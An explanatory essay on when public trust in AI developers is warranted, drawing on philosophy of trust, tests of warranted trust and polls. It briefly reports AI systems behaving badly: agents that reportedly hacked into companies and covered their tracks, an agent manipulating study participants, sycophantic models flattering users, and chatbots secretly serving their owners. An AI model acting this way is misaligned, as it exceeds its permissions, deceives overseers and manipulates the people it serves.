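# Distinguishing warranted from unwarranted public trust in AI developers

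## What it means to trust an AI developer

AI developers are the companies that build and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The term doesn't include the far larger number of banks, hospitals and shops that only use models somebody else built. Most people will never meet anyone who works at an AI developer, yet they depend on these companies. They act on what a chatbot tells them, and they type in medical worries and their employers' secrets. A model that its developer tested badly could also harm people whether or not they use it. Hardly anyone can check from outside how much care a developer takes, so people either trust it or don't, and they can make the mistake of trusting a careless developer or distrusting a careful one.

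Asking whether public trust in an AI developer is warranted means comparing the public's attitude (trust) with a property of the company (trustworthiness). Philosophers have written a good deal about both since the 1980s, but mostly with friends, doctors and strangers in mind, and only some of their work applies to companies. Their disagreements matter in practice because an investigator would look for different things under each account of trustworthiness.

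### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An example from Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* illustrates the difference between reliance, trust and trustworthiness. A customer buys food at a local shop every week and eats it without worrying. Reliance is the customer's behaviour, buying and eating the food on the assumption that it is safe. Trust is the attitude that normally leads to this behaviour, a willingness to depend on the shopkeeper, at some risk, in the expectation that he will do his part. Trustworthiness is a property of the shopkeeper. He is trustworthy if he is able and disposed to keep his stock safe, whatever the customer thinks of him.

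Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." If a poisoner has tampered with food in the only shop nearby, customers will go on buying there, but anxiously. They may now be relying only on a would-be poisoner's fear of the new security guards. Similarly, a clerk whose employer has installed a chatbot may use it all day and think poorly of the company that built it. A large number of users is therefore good evidence of reliance but weak evidence of trust.

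Distrust is more than the absence of trust. A newcomer who has never visited a shop neither trusts nor distrusts the shopkeeper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats the existence of this middle ground as fairly uncontroversial. To distrust the shopkeeper is to believe that he may well fail his customers or act against them. People can distrust him because they think he is careless, even if they don't think he is malicious. Someone who has heard nothing about how a developer tests its models is in the newcomer's position, so a pollster who counts that person as distrustful is mistaken.

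Since trust and trustworthiness are separate things, they can occur in four combinations.

| | The public trusts the developer | The public does not trust the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is trustworthy** | People depend on it and it comes through | People forgo something useful, or pay for precautions they do not need |
| **The developer is untrustworthy** | People are exposed to a harm they do not expect | People keep their distance, or insist on safeguards |

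In ordinary life, people both trust those who don't deserve it and distrust those who do. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. The survey's example of misplaced distrust is people who disbelieve an honest speaker out of prejudice about race, gender or class. With AI developers, it is not obvious that misplaced distrust does less harm than misplaced trust, because a public that refuses to believe a careful company's warning about its own model also makes a serious mistake. Philosophers have paid less attention to misplaced distrust, presumably, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, because they think it does less harm.

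A campaign for "more trust" can reduce unwarranted distrust, but it makes unwarranted trust worse. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a TEDx talk at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim. She said that the people who handed their savings to the fraudulent investment manager Bernard Madoff had trusted too much. The proper aim, she said, is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Philosophers still dispute whether warranted trust must match trustworthiness, rest on good evidence of it, or be caused by it. But on any of these views, judging whether trust in a company is warranted involves considering the company's trustworthiness, and a rising approval rating cannot substitute for that.

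O'Neill also argued that a company cannot rebuild trust itself, because trust is something other people give. It can only be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is. She looked for competence, honesty and reliability, each with respect to a particular task, and her examples show why they have to be checked separately. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter because they forget. Others sincerely believe they can do things that they can't. An honest developer could likewise be unreliable or overestimate its own competence.

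### What makes a party trustworthy

Philosophers mostly agree that trust includes reliance, and that the trusted party must be competent and willing. They disagree about whether trust requires anything more. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, it doesn't. On these views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever motive keeps it low. Critics object that these views fail to distinguish trusting a person from relying on an alarm clock.

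Baier located the difference between trust and mere reliance in goodwill. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on any goodwill towards them. Someone who trusts another person gives them an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they will not take it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that depending on someone's selfishness is therefore not trusting them, however predictable their behaviour is.

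Baier recognized that this is a demanding standard for a business. Her customer may rely on the shopkeeper's interest in profit and may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not interfere with his profits. To check an AI developer for goodwill, an investigator has to find the occasions when care for the public conflicted with income and see which one the company's managers chose. Decisions that were both careful and profitable are little help, since an indifferent company would have made them too.

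Baier's account of trust suggests a second test, which is to ask what exactly people have entrusted to a developer and for what purpose. She described trust as a relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has behaved in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. Similarly, a person who gives a chatbot a contract to summarise has entrusted the contract for that purpose. If the developer then trains its next model on the contract without asking, it may also have behaved in an untrustworthy way, even if it sincerely hopes to make a better product for everybody.

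The view that trust is reliance on goodwill has drawn heavy criticism. Goodwill seems unnecessary, since people trust strangers without presuming any. It also seems insufficient, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones, who at first defended a version of Baier's view, added that the trusted person must also be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones later dropped the appeal to goodwill because it excludes too many trustworthy people if it means friendly feeling, and hardly anyone if it means any decent motive. She still held that a trustworthy party treats the fact that others depend on it as a reason to act. That party may ultimately act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but not from indifference or ill will.

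Jones's condition gives someone investigating a company something more definite to look for than warmth. The investigator can check whether the company's decision-makers know that the public is counting on them for this particular thing, and whether that knowledge has changed a decision. Minutes, internal objections and a postponed launch would all be relevant evidence. It would also matter who has the authority to postpone a launch, because a kind researcher gives the public very little protection without the power to stop a release.

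In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, Russell Hardin explains why one person might trust another: "You value the continuation of our relationship," and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, meaning that your interests come to contain mine. It doesn't require kindness. Checking whether a developer has such an interest is largely a matter of finding out who pays it, how easily they could leave, and how much it would lose if they did.

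The standard objection to Hardin is useful for judging companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, and wants to keep them, only because he enjoys having sexual daydreams about them. He serves most of their interests, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified because they don't know he is objectifying them. An interest in keeping a relationship protects people only where they would notice the injury and could leave. Customers notice wrong answers, but they are much less likely to notice that the developer has kept their conversations or skipped a safety test. People who never bought the product have no relationship to withdraw from, which leaves a serious gap in protection when the harm could still reach them.

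On Katherine Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing they are committed to doing it and relying on them to do it. Anyone who keeps the commitment is trustworthy in that respect, whatever their motive. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, illustrates the idea with a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Planning to eat her leftovers is only reliance, because she hasn't committed to bringing any. If she promises to bring lunch tomorrow, relying on her to do so becomes a matter of trust. Hawley's commitments can be spoken or unspoken, welcome or unwelcome, and can come with a job or role. They need not be made to the person who trusts. For example, a parent can trust their daughter's friend to keep a promise to the daughter to drive her home from a party. By the same reasoning, the public can trust a developer to keep a commitment it made to a regulator.

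This account is the easiest one for an investigator to apply. The investigator finds the commitment, confirms that the company made it, and compares it with what the company did. But a match between the two can be misleading. Bennett describes a friend who promises to come to the pub, forgets, and turns up only because she made the same promise to somebody else. Her arrival is no evidence that she keeps her word, so Bennett requires that the trusted party act because of the commitment. Similarly, if a developer promised to withhold any dangerous model and has not yet built one, it has done what it promised, but that is little evidence that it would withhold one.

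Another difficulty is that commitments can conflict with what people most need from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Andrew Kirton's story of a sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their standing duty to pick up officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. Similarly, the public may well be counting on a developer to delay a launch past the date it promised investors if tests find something alarming.

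Commitments are nevertheless the best starting point for judging a company from outside, because they can be written down and dated. The other accounts of trust then help predict whether the company will keep them. A promise kept for fear of losing customers will probably last as long as the customers are watching. A promise kept because managers care what happens to people may hold up better in a situation nobody foresaw, though it may not last after those managers leave.

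### Machines, companies and the charge of a category error

All of these accounts were first about human beings, and some philosophers think they should apply only to human beings. The sharpest objection is to applying them to AI systems. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, later called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", on the grounds that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lays out the argument in steps. A thing is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards those who trust it, or adheres to moral obligations towards them. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this argument they are not untrustworthy either, because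 the question does not apply to them.

The argument depends on its opening premise, which a number of philosophers reject. Andrea Ferrario and co-authors say a doctor trusts a medical AI system when she relies on it and has stopped gathering information about how well it performs. C. Thi Nguyen similarly takes trust to be reliance plus an unquestioning attitude, which a person can have towards a rope or the ground underfoot. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) uses Kant's neighbours to show that the two views contradict each other. Baier holds that the neighbours merely relied on Kant, but anyone who defines trust as reliance without checking must say they trusted him once they stopped looking at their own clocks.

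Another reply concedes that machines have no motives and places the trust, or part of it, in the people behind them. In Durán and Pozzi's survey, Margit Sutrop holds the simplest version, that trust in AI is really trust in its human designers and developers. Philip Nickel divides trust between the system and its designers. People give discretion to a system, such as a diagnostic tool, and expect it to serve its purpose, but they blame whoever designed it if it fails. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI system as one part of a larger institution. They focus on systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a penalty, and argue that such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the setting, and publicly provides evidence of both.

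Viehoff argues that if nobody can properly trust an AI system, nobody can properly distrust one either, and people lose an ordinary word for a reasonable complaint. Critics of trust in machines tend to overlook this, and it seems a good reason not to police how the public talks. But trusting a system is still different from trusting its developer. A company may handle users' questions carelessly even if its model answers them very well, and a scrupulous company may release a poor model. When another company has built the model into its own product, someone also has to work out which of the two companies made the promise that people are relying on.

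If trust in AI depends on trust in companies, we still have to show that a company is the kind of thing anyone can trust. Baier thought her account of trust would not easily extend to organisations. Hawley went further in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, tentatively arguing that people may need no notion of trustworthiness for groups beyond reliability. She compared an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy without supposing that the machine has given us its word. It makes sense to resent these people even if we don't know who they are, just as a householder resents whoever wrote graffiti on the front door but not the wind that blew litter into the garden.

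Bennett took up the challenge on behalf of groups, observing that during the Covid pandemic a person could happily rely on drug companies to produce a vaccine quickly, because profit drove them, and still not trust them. This example seems to involve the distinction between trust and reliance that Hawley proposed to do without. Companies have commitments because they sign contracts and operate under regulations. They can usually understand those commitments and take steps to meet them, and outsiders can sometimes reason with them. These capacities do not reduce to those of the staff, since an institution may keep its commitments through a complete change of personnel, and a dysfunctional one may thwart the honest people inside it. Clark (2024) likewise argues in a doctoral thesis that organisations can have the capacities that this sort of trustworthiness demands.

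Bennett's view is more convincing, at least for companies with a settled structure and published commitments, though he grants that anger at a company as such is harder to justify than anger at the people who run it. The disagreement makes only a limited difference to someone assessing a developer, because both philosophers would have that person check whether the organisation does what it has committed to do. They differ over how to treat what the company says. Bennett imagines a resident who hears that a local factory is polluting the water. The resident can believe the company's public statement, study the figures it filed with the regulator, or test the waste water. Only believing the public statement requires trust in the company's honesty. A reader who sides with Hawley will treat that statement like an instrument reading and check how accurate the company's past statements have been.

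### Friends, services and guarantees

In his December 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that people make a category error when they think of companies as friends. He separates interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and systems will behave predictably. Someone who asks a friend to take a parcel across town relies on the friend's morals and reputation, while someone who pays the post office relies on laws and technology. Only the second arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service. People confuse the two kinds of trust because English has one word for both, and companies encourage the confusion with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier thinks companies behave as badly as the law and their reputations allow.

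Schneier expects AI to make the confusion much worse. A chatbot talks like a person, and people assume that things are what they appear to be. They will also tell it more than they tell a search engine. When it recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel was the best choice or whether the developer took a commission. Schneier calls such a product a double agent because it appears to work for the user but secretly works for its owner. He adds that people will sometimes have no choice but to use it, so they will have to rely on the company whether or not they trust it.

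The essay is an argument and doesn't measure how often people make this mistake. Its account of companies is also too uniform to settle a particular case. Even if every company behaves as badly as law and reputation permit, companies will differ because laws vary by country and some firms have far more reputation to lose. The same company will also behave differently from task to task, depending on who is watching. Schneier's practical advice still holds that a pleasant conversation with a chatbot is no evidence about its developer, and that anyone who notices themselves treating it as evidence should reconsider their reasoning.

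His account of social trust also offers the best reply to the claim that companies deserve no confidence because they have no heart. A diner doesn't need to know whether the cook is a good person if somebody enforces a health code in the kitchen. O'Neill makes a similar point about the shop where she buys her socks, which will take them back and refund her with no questions asked. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her, which she regards as very good evidence of trustworthiness. Baier might have called this reliance on a well-placed incentive rather than trust, but the distinction hardly matters to the customer as long as the incentive works.

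Whether a rule can replace trust in a company's motives depends on whether customers can detect a breach and whether the harm is small or reversible. A shop selling socks meets these conditions easily, because a customer who is refused a refund knows at once and has lost only the price of the socks. AI models often don't meet them. A developer can refund a subscription, but it cannot take back a leaked medical history, and a customer has no way to discover that somebody skipped a test. Schneier asks for laws whose breach people can recognise, with penalties large enough to change behaviour, and he wants them to bind the companies rather than the machines. When a commitment has that kind of backing, the public can rely mostly on the rule instead of the developer's motives, though it still has to trust the inspectors and the courts. If the commitment is only a blog post that the company may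 edit next year, people still have to guess at the company's motives.

### Putting the trust into words

O'Neill says that a sensible person asked whether she trusts fishmongers would reply, "To do what?" Any judgement about trust in a developer should likewise begin by stating which public trusts which developer to keep which commitment.

A clear claim about trust in an AI developer specifies who trusts which company to keep which commitment. The public might be paying users, people whose writing the company has collected, or everyone in a country, and these groups have different things at stake and different chances of finding out what the company does. The developer is a named company, as opposed to "the AI industry" or a chatbot. The commitment has to be definite enough that even two people who dislike each other could agree on whether the company had kept it. "Acting responsibly" is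 too vague, but "testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release" comes close to being definite enough once someone has settled which abilities and which tests. Identifying the commitment's source also helps, whether it is a law, a contract, a public promise or simply the company's role, because an unspoken commitment is easier to deny.

Take an invented developer that sells a popular chatbot, and three such sentences about it.

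Suppose an AI developer's paying users trust it to answer routine questions accurately. They check its answers in practice every day and can switch to a competitor in minutes, so the company has a strong interest in accuracy. If outside testers also find low error rates, the users' trust is well placed for routine questions.

*The same users trust it to delete their conversations after thirty days, as its privacy policy promises.* Suppose the engineers are capable and the managers candid, but the company has twice found old conversations on a forgotten server and apologised each time. The company is like O'Neill's friend who cannot be relied on to post a letter. Users have grounds to doubt that it will delete their conversations, even if they believe its apologies, so they would do well to keep their medical histories out of the chat.

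*The general public trusts the company to test each model for dangerous abilities before release.* The company has promised to do this, but no outsider has seen a test, no law penalizes the company for skipping one, and customers would not notice if it did. There is no evidence that the company has broken its promise and very little that it has kept it, so it is reasonable neither to trust nor to distrust the company on this point. If the company let an independent laboratory watch the next round of tests and publish what it saw, this third answer could change, though the other two would stay the same.

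## Three ways to test whether trust is warranted

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and most people believe that it does. One investigator compares the public's confidence with how often the developer runs the tests. Another asks what evidence people have for their confidence. A third asks whether people would be less confident if the developer stopped testing. All three could claim to be testing whether the public's trust is warranted, and they could easily reach different answers.

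Researchers use all of these tests, often without saying which. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from 65 papers and reports two incompatible definitions of "warranted trust": trust that matches what a system can do, and trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" both for trust that rests on good evidence and for trust placed in a trustworthy party. The terms "matching test", "justification test" and "causal test" are clearer.

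### Matching, justification and cause

The matching test compares how much people trust a party with how trustworthy it is. In one definition that Mehrotra and colleagues list, trust is appropriate when *p*, the chance a person gives a party of keeping a commitment, equals *q*, the actual chance. If the public thinks a developer is 90% likely to test its next model, and the actual chance is also 90%, the trust passes. The public overtrusts if *p* is higher than *q* and undertrusts if it is lower. John Lee and Katrina See, who studied automated machinery, called this match "calibration". Philosophers call it "well-grounded trust", according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of how different disciplines use the word "trust". A lucky guess can pass, because the test doesn't cover how people arrived at *p*.

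Trust passes the justification test if the person's evidence supports it. It can pass even when the trusted party is a fraud, because good evidence sometimes misleads. Philosophers disagree about whether people must be able to state their reasons. Internalists say they must, at least on reflection. Externalists say it is enough that a reliable process produced the trust, since people pick up on many cues, such as body language, that they could never list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone with a lot at stake should sometimes be able to defend their decision to trust. The internalist version of the test seems best for judging trust in companies, since the causal test covers most of what externalists care about.

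The causal test comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which applies it to trust in AI models. The paper uses "contract" for anything a user relies on a model to do, whether explicit or implicit, and calls a model trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person's trust in model M to keep contract C is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes that trust, and unwarranted otherwise. Trustworthiness causes the trust "if it is theoretically possible to manipulate M's capability to maintain C" in a way that changes the person's trust in M. The manipulation only has to be possible in theory, so nobody has to carry it out. Similarly, distrust is warranted if the model's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

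Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface looks polished. The company's large budget paid for both good designers and good engineers, so the predictions are accurate and the user never comes to harm. But if somebody damaged the model and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much, because the trust comes only from the interface. They conclude that such trust "will not be betrayed, even though it is unwarranted." They also mention a real clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

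Trust can be unwarranted even when it turns out well. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient who trusts an excellent physician merely because he is a remote friend of her sister-in-law. She gets the right drug, but someone who chooses physicians this way will probably end up trusting a bad one too. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, think it too extreme to say that only warranted trust is ethically desirable, since unwarranted trust may occasionally benefit everyone it affects. They are right about single occasions, but people who use an AI developer's products decide again with each new model whether to trust the developer. If they habitually judge by the interface, their trust will eventually be misplaced.

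### Extending the causal test to companies

Jacovi and colleagues did not mean their definition to cover companies. They treat trust in an AI developer as a kind of trust between people, and call the question of whether it is warranted "ill-defined" because intentions and luck complicate human conduct. If someone who is able and willing to keep a promise catches a cold and fails to keep it, it is hard to say whether that person was trustworthy. They say that an AI model, by contrast, has no real intentions and has well-defined capabilities.

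This objection is a good one against asking whether a company is trustworthy in general, but it is weaker when the commitment is narrow. To keep testing its models, a developer needs competent staff, enough time before launch, and a manager who is able and willing to stop a release. Any of these could disappear, and we can sensibly ask whether the public would then trust the developer less. Luck isn't much of a problem either, because the causal test concerns the company's ability and disposition, which one unlucky failure need not change.

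When the test is applied to a company rather than a model, it must vary disposition as well as capability, since a developer could keep an excellent testing laboratory and stop acting on its findings. The results will also be less precise than a model's measured error rate, because investigators have to infer how willing a company is to delay a profitable launch.

### Cases where the tests disagree

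In each of these invented cases, the trust concerns a developer's commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities.

| Who trusts the developer, and why | Does the trust match? | Is it justified? | Does trustworthiness cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user likes the look of the app. The developer tests carefully. | Yes | No | No |
| A well-informed customer relies on a convincing laboratory report. The developer forged it and tests nothing. | No | Yes | No |
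| A customer relies on a convincing report by an auditor who secretly never visited. The developer happens to test carefully. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man follows an auditor's verdict without knowing whether the auditor is any good. The auditor would have failed a careless developer, but this one is careful. | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| An enthusiast reads an honest audit showing that the developer tests for one danger, and concludes that it tests for all of them. | No | No | Yes |
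| An investor relies on last year's honest audit. The developer has since stopped testing. | No | Yes | Yes, but late |

The customer with the forged report did nothing wrong. She looked for evidence and found some that would have convinced any sensible person. An investigator who used only the matching test would put her in the same category as someone who never looked for evidence.

In the case of the auditor who never visited, the customer has good evidence and a true belief, but the two are unconnected. If the developer stopped testing and the auditor still didn't visit, the customer's trust would not change. Ferrario and Loi compare this kind of trust to a Gettier case, a justified belief that is true only by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. They think it has little practical interest. That may be true for a doctor who uses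 a medical system every day, but the public mostly knows AI developers through documents, and few readers can tell a report of a real inspection from a report of an invented one.

The man who follows the auditor has a reliable source but can't say why it is reliable, so internalists and externalists would disagree about whether his trust is justified. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give a non-expert warranted trust "by proxy", provided that only a model capable of keeping its contract could pass the expert's evaluation. For a developer, this means that its conduct must determine the auditor's verdict, and the verdict must determine what the man believes. If he also had good reason to think the auditor competent and independent, his trust would pass all three tests. Ferrario and Loi regard trust that is both justified and warranted in the causal sense as the ideal.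 For a member of the public who cannot examine a developer directly, the best way to reach it is probably through somebody who can.

The enthusiast resembles the physician Ferrario and Loi describe, who stops checking a medical AI system's results because a new feature lets him see summary statistics of its training data. They count his trust as warranted but not justified. He is responding to something real about the system but gives it far too much weight.

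The tests also disagree about distrust in the same way. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of an antisemite who distrusts a sound medical system because the developer's chief executive is Jewish. If the system were dangerous, his distrust would match the facts, but it would be no better justified, and the danger would not have caused it.

### The experiment and what can stand in for it

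Jacovi and colleagues turn their definition into an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust a model.
2. Change how trustworthy the model really is, for instance by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. In the interface example, a researcher would leave the screen unchanged, make the predictions worse, and let people keep using the model. If their average trust dropped from eight out of ten to three, the predictions were responsible for most of it, but if it stayed at eight, something else was responsible. Participants need to have something at stake, because people who already know the answer to a trivial question are not depending on the model.

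*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes this as still the typical way to test whether trust in an AI tool is appropriate, except that in the last step researchers usually measure reliance by counting how often people follow the tool's advice. This shortcut would be risky with developers, since people can keep relying on a developer after they stop trusting it.

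Three kinds of study can stand in for a direct experiment on whether trust in a developer is warranted, though each has its own weakness. Researchers cannot, for example, order Google or DeepSeek to stop testing for dangerous abilities and then poll the public. Such an order would also be indefensible, because it would expose people to the harm that the tests are there to prevent. Researchers also have no second, unchanged copy of the company for comparison.

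**Trust before and after a revealed failure.** Pollsters can ask people about a developer regularly and see what changes when a failure becomes public, but it is hard to tell what people are reacting to. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that tried to manipulate them, and some of them used an interface that exposed its tactics. Those participants rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among participants without the interface, which looks like a sensible response to a revealed failure. But after the researchers had told everybody about the manipulation, both groups also trusted AI in general less than they had at the start. If a scandal at one developer lowers trust in all of them, some of the drop is a response to the news about AI and not to that company's conduct. Pollsters should therefore ask about the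 company's competitors at the same time, and about commitments that the scandal did not involve.

Real failures also tend to come in clusters. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies over the summer and tried to cover their tracks. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Polls in May and November could show that trust in OpenAI had fallen, but it would be hard to tell which of these events had lowered it. Because the reason for the dismissals is disputed, it would also be unclear whether people who lost trust over them were judging OpenAI more accurately.

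A more basic problem is that a revelation changes what people know about a company, not the company itself. The conduct it reveals may have begun years earlier. A sharp fall in trust therefore shows that people respond to bad news once they have it, and the time between the conduct and the fall shows how long their trust did not match the facts.

**Comparisons between developers.** If several developers have made the same commitment, the public should trust those with better records more to keep it. This comparison uses real companies and real public opinion, but differences in wealth can distort it. A rich developer can afford both better testing and better advertising, so trust and trustworthiness may rise together even if the public has never heard about the tests. Comparing developers of similar size and fame helps, as does checking whether public trust in a company changes when its conduct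 does.

The two sides of the comparison must also measure the same thing. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for comparing a user's trust with an AI system's trustworthiness while the two interact. In its logs, every session began with a reading of undertrust, before the user and the system had exchanged a word, because the two scores measured different things. According to the paper, a system's trustworthiness score draws on a wide range of performance and risk measures, whereas estimates of human trust use a much narrower set of signals. Similarly, it makes no sense to subtract answers to a survey question about whether people "trust" a company from an expert's score for its safety testing.

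**Experiments with a fictional company.** Researchers can write descriptions of an invented developer, change only its conduct, and give each version to a random group. One version could say that managers delayed a launch after an alarming test result, and another that they went ahead. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) used a similar design for AI systems. Participants watched videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot that either worked properly or failed. The failing chatbot made false claims, such as that the sky is brown. It would also help to vary something irrelevant, such as how attractive the company's website is. If the website affected trust as much as the launch decision did, that would be a reason to doubt that trust in real companies is warranted.

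Vignette studies are best placed to show cause and effect because they assign participants at random. But researchers tell participants how the company behaved, whereas the public would have to find this out for themselves. Participants also risk nothing by trusting a fictional company. A vignette can show that people would respond to careless testing if they knew about it, but polls and comparisons are needed to see whether people learn about it in practice.

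### Objections to the causal test

Ferrario and Loi point out that a claim about causes "does not justify a specific level of trust." Suppose the chance that a developer tests its next model falls from 90% to 30%, and the public's estimate falls from 95% to 94%. The trust counts as warranted because trustworthiness has affected it, yet the public is now far too confident. The experiment handles this case better than the definition does, because it uses the size of the change to measure how much trust is warranted. But someone still has to decide how large a change is enough, and the natural choice is one that keeps *p* close to *q*, so the causal test depends on the matching test.

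The definition also requires trust to change without saying in which direction, and this is a practical problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them too readily. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more. If its commitment is to give sound advice about a quarrel, the researchers had made it worse at keeping that commitment, yet the definition, read literally, would call the increased trust warranted. This can't be what Jacovi and colleagues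 intended, and the simplest repair is to require trust to rise and fall with trustworthiness.

The definition also sets no deadline for trust to respond to a change in a developer's conduct. If a developer dissolved its testing team in January and newspapers reported it in October, public trust would eventually respond, but people would have spent nine months relying on tests that nobody ran. A reasonable deadline would be the point at which people could still protect themselves, which for a dangerous model may be before its release. By that standard, trust that responds only after something has gone wrong is unwarranted, even if it then falls sharply.

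The public may also respond to some kinds of change and not others. People would hear about a model that helped somebody commit a crime, but they probably wouldn't hear that a developer had cut its testing period from four weeks to one, or that managers had begun to overrule the testers. Trust might then be warranted with respect to scandals but not quiet decline, and an investigator should say which kind of change the verdict covers. An auditor who visits every few months can make a large difference, provided the auditor would notice a gradual decline and report it publicly.

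Benk and Sokol raise a problem that also affects the matching test, which is that someone has to know whether the trusted party did what it was supposed to do. They describe a hiker whose app correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and injures his head. Whether the app deserved his trust depends on whether he was counting on it for the shortest path or a safe one. With a developer, investigators need to settle what counts as a dangerous ability and an adequate test before they measure anything, and then keep those standards fixed. If they use the company's own definition of "dangerous" and the company changes it between two polls, the comparison no longer measures the same thing.

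### Choosing a test

A regulator who wants to know whether people are in danger today should use the matching test. If people are confident that a developer deletes their conversations and it doesn't, they need a warning regardless of how they came to believe it. The test requires an independent estimate of the developer's trustworthiness, which is usually the hardest part to obtain.

The justification test is suited to judging the people who trust. It distinguishes a customer deceived by a forgery from one who never looked, which is relevant when a court or a journalist asks whether the company misled anyone. It is also the only one of the three tests that people can fully apply to their own trust, because they can examine their reasons but can't compare their confidence with facts they don't have.

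The causal test is the best one for predicting whether trust will stay accurate as a company changes, so it is also the best for judging audits and disclosure rules. An audit that every developer passes may leave the public with the right level of trust this year, if every developer happens to be careful, but it won't detect when one of them stops being careful. Baier proposed a related check, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a test of whether the relationship would survive if each side learned what the other relies on to keep it going. Trust fails this check if a developer keeps it only because the public doesn't know the developer has stopped testing. Baier's check suits an outside investigator, because people who start looking for such information have usually begun to lose their trust already.

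Someone deciding whether to trust a developer can still use the main idea of the causal test. When they read a reassuring report, they can ask whether they would be reading the same report if the company had skipped its tests. If so, the report gives them no reason to trust the company more.

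## Measuring how much the public trusts AI developers

To compare the public's trust in a developer with the developer's trustworthiness, we need to measure that trust, and almost every available figure comes from an opinion poll. Depending on the poll and how the answers are added up, 8%, 15%, 27% or 33% of Americans trust the companies behind AI. None of these figures is a mistake. The pollsters asked about different companies and tasks, and the highest and lowest figures come from adding up the answers to the same question in different ways.

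### What Americans told pollsters

Anthropic, an AI developer, ran the largest of the recent polls. For its Anthropic Public Record series, it surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Of those surveyed, 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. The figure was 19% for state and local governments, 20% for the federal government and for international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

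Anthropic's question is about power as much as trustworthiness. Someone can think that a developer tests its models carefully and reports the results honestly, and still not want it to make decisions that affect everybody. A patient can trust a surgeon without wanting surgeons alone to write the law on medical negligence. The label "independent experts" is also flattering, which may account for some of the 43%. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article in *Time*, reports that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests, which is a judgment about motive too.

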